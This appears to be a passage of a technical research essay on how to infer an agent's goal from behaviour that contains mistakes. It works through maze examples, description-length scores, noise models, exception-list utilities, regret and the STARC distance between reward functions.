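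∫ (1 − ε)^(n−k) ε^k dε = 1 / [ (n + 1) × C(n, k) ]

so the behaviour takes log2(n + 1) + log2 C(n, k) bits to encode. The first term is the price of not knowing how often the mouse slips, and the second is the price of not knowing where. For 100 choices, this comes to 6.7 bits with no mistakes, 13.3 with one and 32.8 with five. Coin-flipping takes 100 bits, so the gains over it are 93.3, 86.7 and 67.2 bits.

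A third option is to use whichever error rate fits the behaviour best. For a maze in which all mistakes are equally bad, this is what the predictive measure of MacDermott and colleagues does. The three measures compare as follows, in bits:

| Mistakes in 100 choices | Tail-probability fit (coin-flip prior) | Gain over coin flips, ε averaged out | Gain over coin flips, best error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
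| 0 | 100.0 | 93.3 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| 5 | 73.8 | 67.2 | 71.4 |
| 10 | 55.9 | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| 20 | 30.7 | 24.5 | 27.8 |

The first two measures differ by between 6 and 7 bits in every row, so the choice between them hardly affects how goals rank when mistakes are few and equally bad. They disagree when mistakes are very frequent. Because C(n, k) equals C(n, n − k), averaging over ε, like the predictive measure, rates a mouse that gets every junction wrong as highly as a perfect one. With more than two options at each junction, the averaged measure mostly stops doing this, because there are then many ways of being wrong.

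### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues developed their formula to decide whether a system has a goal. They compare explaining the system as a *device*, which maps inputs directly to outputs, with explaining it as an *agent*, which is described by the function it optimises. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it's cold" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. They give each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, compute how probable the observed behaviour is under each, and apply Bayes' rule.

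The experiment used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four balloons, coloured red, green, blue and magenta. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle's goal was to reach one of the balloons, with occasional slips. Under the device hypotheses, its next move depended only on its last move and on what was directly in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 10^14 deterministic devices. The experimenters steered the triangle along six trajectories. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory in natural-log units, so lower numbers mean better explanations.

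| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps (36 would do) | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Heads for magenta, then changes to green | 64.49 | 30.30 | agent |
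| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

The slow trip to the blue balloon shows that a goal can still score well despite many mistakes. If the triangle never bumped into a wall, it made 51 moves towards the balloon and 15 away from it, an error rate of 23 per cent. "Wants the blue balloon" still scores 11.5 units, or about 17 bits, higher than the devices, because the balloon is so hard to reach that hardly any simple device would get there.

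For the triangle that changed its target, the result depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. If an agent must have one goal throughout, much of the trajectory consists of mistakes whichever goal that is, so the agent's figure is 92.14 and the device is the better explanation. The agent's figure is 30.30 if the model also allows the goal to change, with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, because the trajectory can then be explained as two fairly clean pursuits, one after the other. This model used a mixture of 50 fixed values of ε, since averaging over ε by the formula didn't combine well with it.

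The evidence covers only six trajectories, which the experimenters chose, and four candidate goals. The winning explanation can also be a poor one. For the random walk, guessing uniformly among four moves for 100 steps gives 138.63, which is better than either explanation, but the test still assigns "device" a probability of 0.92 because it compares only those two explanations.

### A few very unreliable actions

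The ε-greedy model assumes that the agent is equally unreliable at every step. Often, though, a small part of the behaviour is very bad and the rest is good. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, give the example of taxi drivers, most of whom take sensible routes while a few are new to the job or cheat their passengers. Earlier methods mostly trusted all demonstrations equally, so a few bad trips could distort the inferred reward.

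Their solution starts from the Boltzmann-rational model but gives each action its own α between 0 and 1. When α is close to 0, all actions are about equally probable whatever the reward, so the observed action carries almost no information about the goal. They write α as e^(−γ²) and give γ a Laplace distribution, whose sharp peak at zero makes most actions count as reliable and whose long tails allow a few to count as almost worthless. The method alternates between estimating the rewards given the current α values and estimating the α values given those rewards, until neither changes.

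Averaging over γ nearly removes the problem of the cat. With α fixed at 1, a mistake that loses 500 units of value lowers the score by 721 bits. If we instead average over γ, using a Laplace distribution of scale 1 for illustration, the same mistake has a probability of about 0.04 and lowers the score by about 4.5 bits. The penalty still has no upper limit, but for large losses it grows only like the square root of the logarithm of the value lost. With a normal distribution, it would grow like the logarithm itself.

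Zheng and colleagues first tested their method on simulated grids in which each square carried a random penalty and the agent had to reach an exit while keeping its total penalty low. They made 10 per cent of the trajectories anomalous by drawing their α from a distribution with mean 0.1, and used a distribution with mean 0.9 for the rest. They compared their method with a version that used a normal distribution for γ and with a standard Bayesian method that treats every action as reliable. Their method was the most accurate at recovering the rewards, ranking actions and spotting the anomalous trajectories, and the standard method did poorly at all three.

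The second test used more than 3,000 taxi trips from Shenzhen, over about 500 road segments. Ten per cent of the training trips had no passengers or had obvious detours. The researchers tested how well each method predicted a held-out 15 per cent of the trips, all with passengers. Their method's negative log-likelihoods clustered around 0.04, where 0 is perfect prediction, and the other two methods did clearly worse. Performance could fall when they made the Laplace distribution narrower, since the model then tolerates less noise.

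In the simulations, the noise came from much the same model that the method assumes, which gives the method an advantage. The taxi data are a fairer test, but many of the "anomalous" drivers were looking for a passenger, not making mistakes. The method gives their actions little weight because those actions don't serve the goal of most of the other drivers, and it would do the same if these drivers were bad at navigating.

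### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure of MacDermott and colleagues, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, also allows for incompetent agents, but it does so by fitting one level of competence to the whole policy. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, they take the policy that reaches exactly that level and is otherwise as random as possible. Then they choose the one that best predicts the actual behaviour:

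MEG(U, π) = max over these policies of [ expected log-probability of π's actions − expected log-probability under uniform guessing ]

In ordinary sequential problems these policies are Boltzmann-rational, so finding the best one means finding the best α. The grid mouse scores 0.19 in natural-log units, compared with 0.69 for a perfect mouse, so missing one piece in five removes almost three quarters of the score.

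Fitting α also makes the score independent of the units of utility. If we instead fix α at 1, the average log-probability of a perfect mouse's moves is −0.13. Doubling all the utilities raises this to −0.018 and doubles how much a mistake lowers the score, although neither the mouse nor its goal has changed.

The experiment tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner without entering the cliff squares between them, while a wind pushes it up an extra square with probability 0.3. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 in the cliff and −1 on every other square. Each policy received two scores, one for this reward function and one that was the highest found among utility functions that a small neural network can represent, with no penalty for complexity.

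The first experiment used ε-greedy policies, with ε raised from 0.1 to 0.9. As expected, scores fell as ε rose. The score for the true reward was 2.4 at ε = 0.1, 0.95 at 0.3 and 0.20 at 0.5, and was close to zero from 0.7 on. The best score over the network's utility functions was 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9 at the same three values, and about 0.1 from 0.7 on. But even at ε = 0.1, some other utility function scored more than ten times as high as the reward used to build the policy. A likely reason is that a Boltzmann-rational agent makes disastrous mistakes less often than small ones, whereas an ε-greedy agent slips as often next to the cliff as anywhere else. The true reward then has the same problem as in the example of the mouse that met the cat, and a utility function that penalizes the cliff less avoids it.

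The second experiment used optimal policies, which make no mistakes, for goals of one, two, three and four squares. The true reward scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Its score was lower for the larger goals because more policies do well when the goal is easy, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the goal. The best score over the network's utility functions stayed between 32 and 36, because the optimal policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to satisfy by accident. With a one-square goal, the network's average of 34.3 was below the true reward's 37.8, which shows that the search can miss the best function and gives only a lower bound.

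If the two experiments used the same settings, the score for the original one-square goal fell from 37.8 with no noise to 2.4 at ε = 0.1. The drop is much steeper than in the maze, where ten mistakes in a hundred roughly halve the fit.

Two almost identical policies can get arbitrarily different scores if one action sends them to different places, even when that action isn't a mistake. In any given problem the difference is limited, because each choice between two options contributes at most one bit, but the limit grows with the length of the history. In the 100-junction maze, two policies can differ by at most 100 bits. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an observer might separate true goals from accidental ones by changing the environment and checking whether the goal still predicts behaviour.

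### Mistakes by language models

MacDermott and colleagues note that we would learn little from applying such a measure directly to the text a language model produces, because a contrived utility function could fit that text perfectly. Researchers have mostly studied tasks with an outcome outside the text, or the model's internal activations.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) scores a policy by the probability of getting it by drawing a random reward function and choosing a near-optimal policy for it, divided by the probability of getting it by drawing a policy at random. A few mistakes therefore matter only to the extent that they take the policy out of the near-optimal range. Since these probabilities are hard to compute, Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to estimate the ratio. In small artificial environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most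 useful feature was whether the policy got stuck in a state that leads back to itself. They then fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a training signal either on every token or on only one or ten tokens per text, to imitate frequent and rare rewards. A classifier trained on the models' activations could tell these copies apart, even on a second set of maths problems. This is only indirect evidence about goals, because the classifier detects how a model was trained.

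A language model may fail at a task because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by comparing a model's performance with what it could achieve by fully using its capabilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means performance no better than random. One task is to build a tower from blocks. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it does as well as its measurements allow, because mistakes it couldn't have avoided don't lower the score.

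Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the source of a model's mistakes in its activations. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate text versions of grid mazes towards a goal square. Its moves were optimal 97.3 per cent of the time on 7 by 7 grids and 78.7 per cent of the time on 15 by 15 grids. Using classifiers trained on the activations, they then reconstructed a rough map of how the model represented its own position, the goal and the walls. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on this reconstructed map. So more than half of the apparent noise may come from mistaken beliefs about the maze, and an observer who counts those moves against the goal would underestimate how well it explains the model's behaviour.

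That share is probably too high, because a wrong move can match an inaccurate map by luck. The classifiers got about three quarters of the squares right at best, and the model's moves overall matched the reconstructed maps less often (82.5 per cent) than they matched the real mazes (about 87 per cent).

Some of the model's mistakes had a pattern. Arghal and colleagues put a key in one maze that had no door for it to open. The model picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards it. Under every measure that treats mistakes as independent, each of these moves lowers the goal's score separately, although adding a preference for keys to the goal would take only a few extra bits and account for most of them.

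## When does a goal that includes the mistakes win?

A preference for keys would account for most of the language model's wrong moves in the maze with the useless key, because those moves follow a pattern. An observer can also include mistakes that follow no pattern in the goal, but only by adding them one at a time. If a mouse misses the cheese at junctions 7, 31, 58 and 90, we can say that it made no mistakes because it wants cheese everywhere except at those four junctions, where it wants to avoid cheese.

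An *exception-list utility* is the original goal plus a list of places where the reward changes sign. It resembles the contrived utility U_π, which encodes the whole policy, but it is much shorter because it lists only the mistakes. For 100 two-way choices with no pattern, copying the whole policy takes at least 100 bits. If the cheese-counter takes 8 bits, a cheese-counter with five exceptions takes about 44 and fits the behaviour as perfectly as the full copy.

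### The price of a list

The maze with 100 junctions shows when listing the mistakes improves the fit by more bits than it adds to the program. As before, the numbers are made up, the fit is tail-probability fit, and the prior is a fair coin flip at every junction. The mouse makes k mistakes, and specifying where they occur takes log2 C(100, k) bits. Suppose the program needs another 10 bits to state the number of exceptions and reverse the reward at each one.

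The exception-list goal has a fit of 100 bits, because no other list of turns does as well by it. The plain goal loses some fit with each mistake, but it doesn't have to pay for a list. The cheese-counter's own 8 bits are part of both goals and cancel out, so the plain goal leads by

λ × [ log2 C(100, k) + 10 ] − log2 [ C(100, 0) + C(100, 1) + … + C(100, k) ]

With five mistakes, the list takes log2 C(100, 5) + 10 = 26.17 + 10 = 36.17 bits. The plain goal loses 26.24 bits of fit, so at λ = 1 it leads by 36.17 − 26.24 = 9.92 bits (rounded only at the end).

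| Mistakes | Fit the plain goal has lost | Length of the list | Plain goal's lead, λ = 1 | Plain goal's lead, λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.66 | 16.64 | 9.99 | 4.99 |
| 4 | 21.96 | 31.90 | 9.94 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 26.24 | 36.17 | 9.92 | −0.93 |
| 10 | 44.14 | 53.98 | 9.83 | −6.36 |
| 20 | 69.26 | 78.86 | 9.60 | −14.06 |

At λ = 1 the plain goal's lead is always close to the 10-bit overhead, because C(100, k) is by far the largest term in the sum. The list of mistakes therefore uses about 10 bits more than it saves. At a steady error rate of 5 per cent, the whole sum is only about 1.06 times its largest term however many junctions there are, so the lead stays at about 9.9 bits.

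The 10 bits depend on the programming language. Usually enough data outweigh the constant by which two languages can differ, but here more data don't help, because each further mistake adds nearly the same amount to the total for either goal. In a language with a built-in command for exceptions, the overhead might be 2 bits. A language could even have short programs for cheese-counters with exceptions and a longer one for the plain cheese-counter, and then the list would win at λ = 1 too. We can't determine which language to use from the mouse's behavior.

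Kosoy's measure of agency in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* changes only by a constant when the language for describing policies and goals changes. She asks whether the inferred utility function is also stable, which she doubts for arbitrary policies but expects for highly agentic ones. The mouse gives some reason to doubt it even for highly agentic policies. With five mistakes, the plain goal scores 65.8 bits and the exception list 55.8, so the mouse clearly has some goal, but which of the two it has still depends on the language.

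### One more mistake

The observer also chooses the weight λ. At λ = 0.7, each bit of description lowers the score by only 0.7 bits. With four mistakes, the list takes away 0.7 × 31.90 = 22.33 bits and adds back 21.96, so the plain goal wins by 0.37. With five, it takes away 0.7 × 36.17 = 25.32 bits and adds back 26.24, so the exception list wins by 0.93. One more noisy action changes the best explanation from "wants cheese" to "wants cheese, except at these five junctions".

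A goal that lists only some of the five mistakes as exceptions scores lower than both the plain goal and the goal that lists all five, because it has the overhead of a list and still leaves mistakes unexplained. So the ascribed goal goes from no exceptions to five in one step, and the first four mistakes, which had counted as slips, now count as things the mouse wanted.

The programming language now determines how many mistakes it takes for the exception list to win. It takes one mistake with an overhead of 2 bits and eleven with an overhead of 20 bits.

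For any λ below 1, the plain goal eventually loses if the mouse keeps making mistakes, so the rule ends up treating a steady rate of error as preference. The plain goal's lead is roughly 10λ − (1 − λ) log2 C(n, k) for k mistakes in n choices, and the second term grows without limit. A λ closer to 1 only delays the switch. At λ = 0.9 and with 1,000 choices, the exception list wins from the twelfth mistake. Above λ = 1, the second term changes sign, so each further mistake adds to the plain goal's lead and the rule continues to treat the mistakes as errors.

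### When the list wins by hundreds of bits

With a prior that favours simple policies, the exception list can also win at λ = 1. In the maze with 1,000 choices and four locked boxes, for example, perfect play takes a 50-bit rule for the ordinary junctions and a 950-bit code for the boxes. Suppose the mouse opens every box but takes a wrong turn at some ordinary junctions, and the plain goal of collecting cheese takes 30 bits.

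After three mistakes, the fit is still about 1,000 bits and the plain goal scores 970. After the fourth mistake, the 50-bit rule collects 996 pieces, as many as the mouse, so the fit falls to 50 bits and the plain goal's score falls to 50 − 30 = 20.

A goal could instead ignore the four junctions where the mouse slipped and count cheese everywhere else. The mouse has collected every piece that counts under this goal, including those in the boxes, and any policy that does as well needs the code, so the fit is still about 1,000 bits. Naming four junctions out of 1,000 takes 35 bits, and with the same overhead of 10 the whole goal takes 75, which gives a score of 925. Even if the list took twice as many bits, the score would be 880. This goal is about 900 bits ahead of the plain goal, whereas with three mistakes the goal that ignored them would have been 37 bits behind.

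A goal that rewards the four wrong turns scores even higher than one that ignores them. Any policy that achieves this goal perfectly must also contain the list of wrong turns, so the list adds about as much to the fit as to the description length, and the score returns to near 970. For the same reason, after three mistakes such a goal roughly ties with the plain one, and which scores higher depends on the description language.

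These figures depend on several assumptions, including that the boxes need a long code that a policy can't find by luck and that all the boxes share one code. If all 1,000 choices had two options, four mistakes could lower the fit by little more than 35 bits, and a list that ignored them would need at least as many bits as it recovered. If the boxes had four separate codes, each mistake would lower the plain goal's fit by about one code's worth, so the loss would come in smaller steps.

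The location of the mistakes also matters. If the mouse had failed at the four boxes and got everything else right, it would have the same 996 pieces, but nothing in its behaviour would show that it knew the code. A goal that ignored the boxes would then have a fit of only about 50 bits and score lower than the plain goal. The exception list wins in the original case because tail-probability fit depends only on the total. Opening the boxes is excellent evidence that the mouse is after cheese, but the plain goal loses all credit for it once a simple rule reaches the same total in another way. The list restores that credit, but only by treating four ordinary slips as deliberate or indifferent.

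### Rewarding an exact copy

An extreme version of a goal that includes the mistakes is a utility function that rewards acting exactly like one particular brain. *PreDCA* gives a formula for how probable a utility function is. If the prior over policies is uniform and there are N possible actions at each step, a random policy matches each further action of the brain with probability 1/N. Each further action therefore makes this utility function N times as probable, before the penalty for the length of its description.

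That penalty can cancel the gain. Specifying one of N actions takes log2 N bits, which is exactly what the action adds to the fit. With eight possible actions, each action adds 3 bits to both the penalty and the fit. If the brain's actions had no pattern, the utility function that copies them would gain nothing at λ = 1, even under the uniform prior.

A brain's actions do have a pattern, however, because a mechanism of limited size produces them. Suppose, for illustration, that a program for the brain takes a billion bits and that the brain's policy covers ten billion two-way choices, counting every history it might face. Under the uniform prior, the utility function that rewards copying this policy has a fit of ten billion bits, takes about one billion bits to specify, and scores about nine billion. The prior gives it this high score for the same reason that a stone could look more goal-directed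 than a mouse.

A prior that favours simple policies removes this rival, as it removed U_π, by bringing its score close to zero, but this works only against a goal that copies the whole policy. In the maze with the boxes, which already uses a simplicity prior, a goal that copied all the mouse's actions would score about zero, while the goal that ignores four of them scores 925. A goal that makes exceptions only for the mistakes is penalised only for those exceptions and keeps the score from the rest of the behaviour.

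Kosoy wants to use the inferred goal in an AI that receives a person's policy and pursues the same goals "but significantly better". If the AI inferred the exception list, it would repeat the person's mistakes on purpose. She notes that the inference can presumably be exact only for an agent that is already optimal, and that for any other agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel the benefit of pursuing it better.

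### Charging more for complexity

The simplest repair is a larger λ. Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a rule of almost exactly this form. A learner sees m examples with yes-or-no labels and picks the predictor that minimises

λ × description length + log2 C(m, number of errors)

If we treat a goal as a predictor of two-way choices, this is the same contest as in the maze, except that it uses only the largest term of the sum, C(m, k), in place of the whole sum. Zhu and Srebro ask how often the chosen predictor errs on new examples as m grows, in the worst case over all languages and sources of data.

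At λ = 1, the rule eventually does as well as the best predictor if the errors match the rule's noise model, which is independent flips at a constant rate. Otherwise it may not. When the best predictor errs 5 per cent of the time, the worst-case formula gives the rule a limiting error rate of 18 per cent at λ = 1 and about 25 per cent at λ = 0.7.

Their proof shows how this can happen. In a very long list of goals that each match the mouse at 83 per cent of junctions, with independent errors, some goal far down the list will match every turn in a long history by luck. Pointing to that goal takes −log2 0.83 = 0.27 bits per junction. Listing the errors of the best goal, which is right 95 per cent of the time, takes 0.29. The lucky goal therefore wins, but at new junctions it is wrong 17 per cent of the time. It is worse than an exception list because it doesn't contain the true goal.

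Zhu and Srebro prove that the problem disappears in the limit if λ grows with the amount of data, m, but more slowly than m/log m, for instance in proportion to √m. If λ grows as fast as a large enough multiple of m, the rule can select a predictor for its simplicity alone, regardless of the data. These are worst-case results for independent examples, and a mouse's successive choices may not be independent. Still, the results give a reason to set λ above 1 when nobody knows what the mistakes are like.

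A larger λ also makes it harder to recognise real preferences. Suppose that the mouse's five mistakes are all at junctions that smell of cat, and that adding "avoids the smell of cat" to the goal takes 12 bits. This preference explains 26.2 bits' worth of mistakes, so it wins at λ = 1. Ignoring constants, the error bound of Zhu and Srebro is smallest when λ = √(m / (description length + log m)), where m is the number of choices. For 100 choices and an 8-bit goal, this λ is about 2.6. The preference's 12 bits then count as 31.4, which is more than 26.2, so the preference loses and the observer attributes the mouse's caution to carelessness. The observer would recognise the preference after 400 choices with the same error rate, because the evidence grows faster than λ does.

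In the maze with the boxes, no value of λ makes the plain goal win. The plain goal scores higher than the goal that ignores four slips only if λ is above about 21. But once λ is above 1.7, a constant utility function that takes 1 bit scores higher than the plain goal, so the observer would conclude that the mouse doesn't care about anything.

### Modelling the mistakes

Another repair is to say in advance how often an agent with a goal makes mistakes. The result depends on how much the observer assumes. Averaging over all error rates, as Orseau and colleagues do, changes very little. The k mistakes then add log2 C(100, k) bits to the plain goal's fit term, and the same amount plus the overhead to the exception list's description. At λ = 1 the plain goal leads by exactly 10 bits for every k. At λ = 0.7 it leads by 0.43 bits with four mistakes and trails by 0.85 with five, so the winner changes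 at the same point as before.

Fixing the error rate helps more. If the observer assumes that any agent slips at 5 per cent of junctions, the plain goal leads by 14.9 bits with five mistakes at λ = 1, and the lead grows by about 0.07 bits per choice if the mouse continues to slip at that rate. The exception list now has a disadvantage beyond its length, because a mouse that wanted the five odd turns should still slip at about one junction in twenty, but the list implies that it never does. In the long run the exception list can win only if λ is below about 0.74. A model that predicts each choice also solves the problem with the boxes, because it gives the plain goal credit for every box the mouse opens, whatever the total.

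But the observer has to get the error rate from somewhere. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (2021) trains a system to imitate demonstrations, some of them bad, by learning a weight for each one so that suspect demonstrations count for little. Similarly, the user has to supply the minimum number of demonstrations that can be trusted, and the weights must add up to that number. Zheng and colleagues' robust Bayesian approach, which gives each action its own reliability, also assumes that most of the behaviour is sound. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the aim of such inference as robustness to small numbers of bad demonstrations.

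Mindermann and Armstrong argue that observing the agent in any number of environments can't supply these assumptions, and that a preference for simplicity can't replace them. A 5 per cent error rate is a modest example of what they call a normative assumption. If the mouse really dislikes five particular junctions, for reasons nobody can see, an observer who assumes 5 per cent noise will mistake those preferences for errors.

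### Goals about states only

The exception list works because it can reward a wrong turn at one moment and punish the same turn at another. An observer could rule this out by considering only utility functions over states of the world, such as how much cheese the mouse has eaten. Suppose the mouse faces the same junction 100 times and takes the wrong turn five times. If the state doesn't include the time or the visit number, a utility function over states can't value the cheese on 95 visits and not on the other five. The exception list is then excluded for any λ and any language.

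The restriction is much weaker in a maze where the mouse passes each junction once. "Has eaten the cheese at junction 31" is a state, so an observer can write the whole list in terms of states. To exclude the list, the observer would have to describe the world more coarsely, for example by recording only the total amount of cheese. The result then depends on which differences between situations the observer counts as real, much as the margin depended on the programming language.

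Kosoy also wants goals to be about the world. She points out that an agent can care about things it never observes, such as how many people have malaria, and she defines rewards over the states of an *ontology*, a description of what the world contains. But her definition isn't meant to exclude exception lists. It lets the reward depend on the action as well as the state, and in its general form on the whole history. This is useful because some goals are about actions or their order. A person who wants to keep a promise cares about what she does and what she said earlier. A mouse might want to alternate between cheese and water, and an observer who allowed only goals about the current amount of cheese would count half the mouse's choices as mistakes.

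Instead of excluding a goal with an exception list, one could count it as the same goal as the plain one. Kosoy calls two utility functions *locally equivalent* if, around every possible course of events, one is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. Over an infinite future, a goal with finitely many exceptions is locally equivalent to the plain goal, because once the exceptions are in the past they only add a constant. She conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, they must be locally equivalent, but the conjecture is false as stated, and other versions remain open. The definition is also very permissive, since two goals that disagree about everything a mouse does in its lifetime are locally equivalent if they agree about everything afterwards.

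## How far apart can the goals on either side of a jump be?

Whether a jump matters depends on what someone does with the ascribed goal. Imagine an assistant that takes over the mouse's choices and pursues whatever goal the observer names. If the observer's answer jumps from goal U to goal V, the assistant starts pursuing V. This does harm only if the best policy for V is bad by the standard of U. *Regret* measures the loss as a share of everything there was to lose:

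regret = [ U's value for its own best policy − U's value for V's best policy ] / [ U's value for its best policy − U's value for its worst policy ]

If V has several best policies, we take the one that is worst by U.

In the maze with 100 junctions, the answer can jump from "wants cheese" to "wants cheese, except at these five junctions". An assistant pursuing the second goal collects 95 pieces instead of 100, so the regret is 5 per cent. If the answer jumps from cheese to water, the assistant goes to the water on every visit, so the regret is 100 per cent.

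We can't infer the regret from the scores. In the maze with the locked boxes, the goal that ignored four slips scored about 900 bits better than the plain goal, but an assistant pursuing it would miss at most 4 of the 1,000 pieces. The cheese and water goals have equal scores at p = 0.484, yet choosing the wrong one loses everything.

### Losses in a new setting

The 5 per cent figure applies only to the maze where the observer watched the mouse. In a new maze made up entirely of the five listed junctions, an assistant with the exception list would avoid all the cheese. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) point out in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true rewards, so nobody can bound the loss without knowing where the inferred reward will be used. This is a problem because people usually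 infer a goal, rather than copy the behaviour, so that they can use it somewhere new.

Optimising one reward function in place of another can cause zero regret in one environment and maximal regret once the environment's dynamics change. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent moves around a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any step that goes right, diagonals included, and −1 for any step that goes left. Another might give −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each right-hand diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Trying to move right earns 1 on average under both, since (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1. Trying to move left earns −1, and trying to move up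 or down earns 0. The two functions therefore rank all policies on this grid identically, so no behaviour on it could reveal which one the agent is optimising. If the grid stops being slippery and every move goes straight, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

With a simplicity penalty, the first function here would score better because it is easier to describe. That advantage would come entirely from the penalty, not from the agent's behaviour.

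### Measuring the distance between goals

If we write two goals as lists of rewards, the ordinary distance between the lists doesn't reliably measure how far apart the goals are. A mouse that values cheese at 1,000 wants the same thing as a mouse that values it at 1, but their lists are far apart. The lists can also be almost the same when the goals are opposite, as with one mouse that values cheese at 0.001 and another that values it at −0.001.

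Skalse and Abate instead use the *STARC distance* (short for standardised reward comparison), which has three steps.

1. Remove the differences that never affect the ranking of policies. There are two kinds besides scale. *Potential shaping* pays the agent for entering a state and takes the payment back when it leaves. Formally, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor. *Redistribution* shifts reward among the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average, as on the slippery grid. Of all the reward functions that differ from the original only in these ways, take the one with the smallest sum of squares.
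2. Rescale this function by dividing it by its length, the square root of its sum of squares. If the length is zero, the agent is indifferent between all policies, and the function stays as it is.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two results:

d(R₁, R₂) = ½ ‖ s(R₁) − s(R₂) ‖

where s(R) is the standardised and rescaled version of R. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways.

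For the maze, the plain goal assigns 1 to the turn with cheese and 0 to the other. Both turns lead to the same next junction, so potential shaping can subtract ½ from each, leaving ½ and −½. The 100 junctions give a vector of 200 such numbers with length √50 = 7.07, so rescaling it to length 1 makes each number 0.0707 or −0.0707. Reversing five junctions changes ten of these numbers by 0.1414 each. The ordinary distance is √(10 × 0.02) = 0.447, and half of that is 0.22.

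| The answer jumps from "wants cheese" to | Regret | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wants cheese, but ignores 5 of 100 junctions | up to 5% | 0.11 |
| Wants cheese, but avoids it at 5 of 100 junctions | 5% | 0.22 |
| Doesn't care about anything | up to 100% | 0.50 |
| Wants water instead | 100% | 1.00 |

(Skalse and Abate also put unrelated reward functions at about 0.5, but for two functions at right angles the formula gives 0.71.)

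This distance is useful because it bounds regret. An agent can change its policy without doing worse by the new goal and still lose by the old one. Skalse and Abate show that the largest such loss, as a share of the old goal's full range, lies between two positive constant multiples of the STARC distance. Any other distance with both bounds agrees with STARC up to constant factors. An older measure called EPIC has neither bound, and it can put two reward functions almost as far apart as possible even though they differ only by redistribution.

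However, the constants depend on the environment, and the distance can differ considerably from the worst loss. A mouse that collects all 100 pieces could instead skip the cheese at the five listed junctions and at five others. The exception-list goal rates this as no worse, because the five gains and five losses cancel, but the mouse ends up with 10 fewer pieces. With k exceptions among n junctions, the worst loss is 2k/n and the distance is √(k/n). A single exception in 100 therefore puts the goals 0.10 apart, though the loss is at most 2 per cent. So even a small STARC distance can overstate how serious a disagreement is.

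### Opposite goals that produce similar behaviour

Once we can measure the distance between two goals and between two policies, we can ask whether a small change in the observed policy always leads to a small change in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate assume that the observer has a *behavioural model*, which predicts the policy an agent with a given reward function will follow. They also assume that the observer infers a reward function whose predicted policy matches the observed one.

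They prove (Theorem 2) that policy changes of size up to δ never cause errors larger than ε if and only if reward functions more than ε apart always lead to policies more than δ apart. Otherwise, an agent might behave exactly as the model predicts for a reward function far from its own, and the observer would infer the wrong function.

Theorem 3 shows that the common models of noisy agents fail this condition. It covers any model in which the policy depends continuously on the reward, including the Boltzmann-rational model. It uses the STARC distance for rewards and ordinary distance, or something similar, for policies, and it requires that the candidates include every reward function of some fixed size. In this setting, no limit on the change in the policy, however strict, keeps the error below its maximum of 1.

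According to an appendix, this happens because a continuous model must give similar policies to numerically close reward functions, and these can represent opposite goals, such as a faint preference for cheese and a faint preference for water. A Boltzmann-rational mouse with α = 1 that values getting the cheese at 0.01 and missing it at −0.01 goes to the cheese with probability 0.505, or 0.495 if the signs are reversed.

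Even if nobody has such faint preferences, requiring every candidate reward function to have a reasonable size would not rule them out, because a large part of a reward function may have no effect on behaviour. A mouse that values getting the cheese at 10.01 and missing it at 9.99 has large rewards but still goes to the cheese with probability 0.505.

A stricter requirement avoids the theorem. The observer can remove the parts of the utility function that don't affect the ranking, then require what remains to have length 1. The mouse must then value the cheese at 0.71 or −0.71, and with α = 1 it goes to the cheese with probability 0.80 or 0.20. These two mice are easy to tell apart. But the observer has assumed that no mouse goes there with a probability between 0.20 and 0.80, and those are the mice whose goals were hard to infer.

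### Why the theorem doesn't settle the matter for the score

Theorem 3 doesn't apply to the score of fit minus description length, because the theorem requires uncountably many candidates and the complexity penalty leaves only finitely many that can win. If these all predict different policies, there is a smallest gap between the predictions, and by Theorem 2 the observer can tolerate any change smaller than that gap. When α is fixed, the gap may be tiny, because a short program can specify a number as small as 2^−1000, and two mice with opposite preferences of that strength would behave almost identically.

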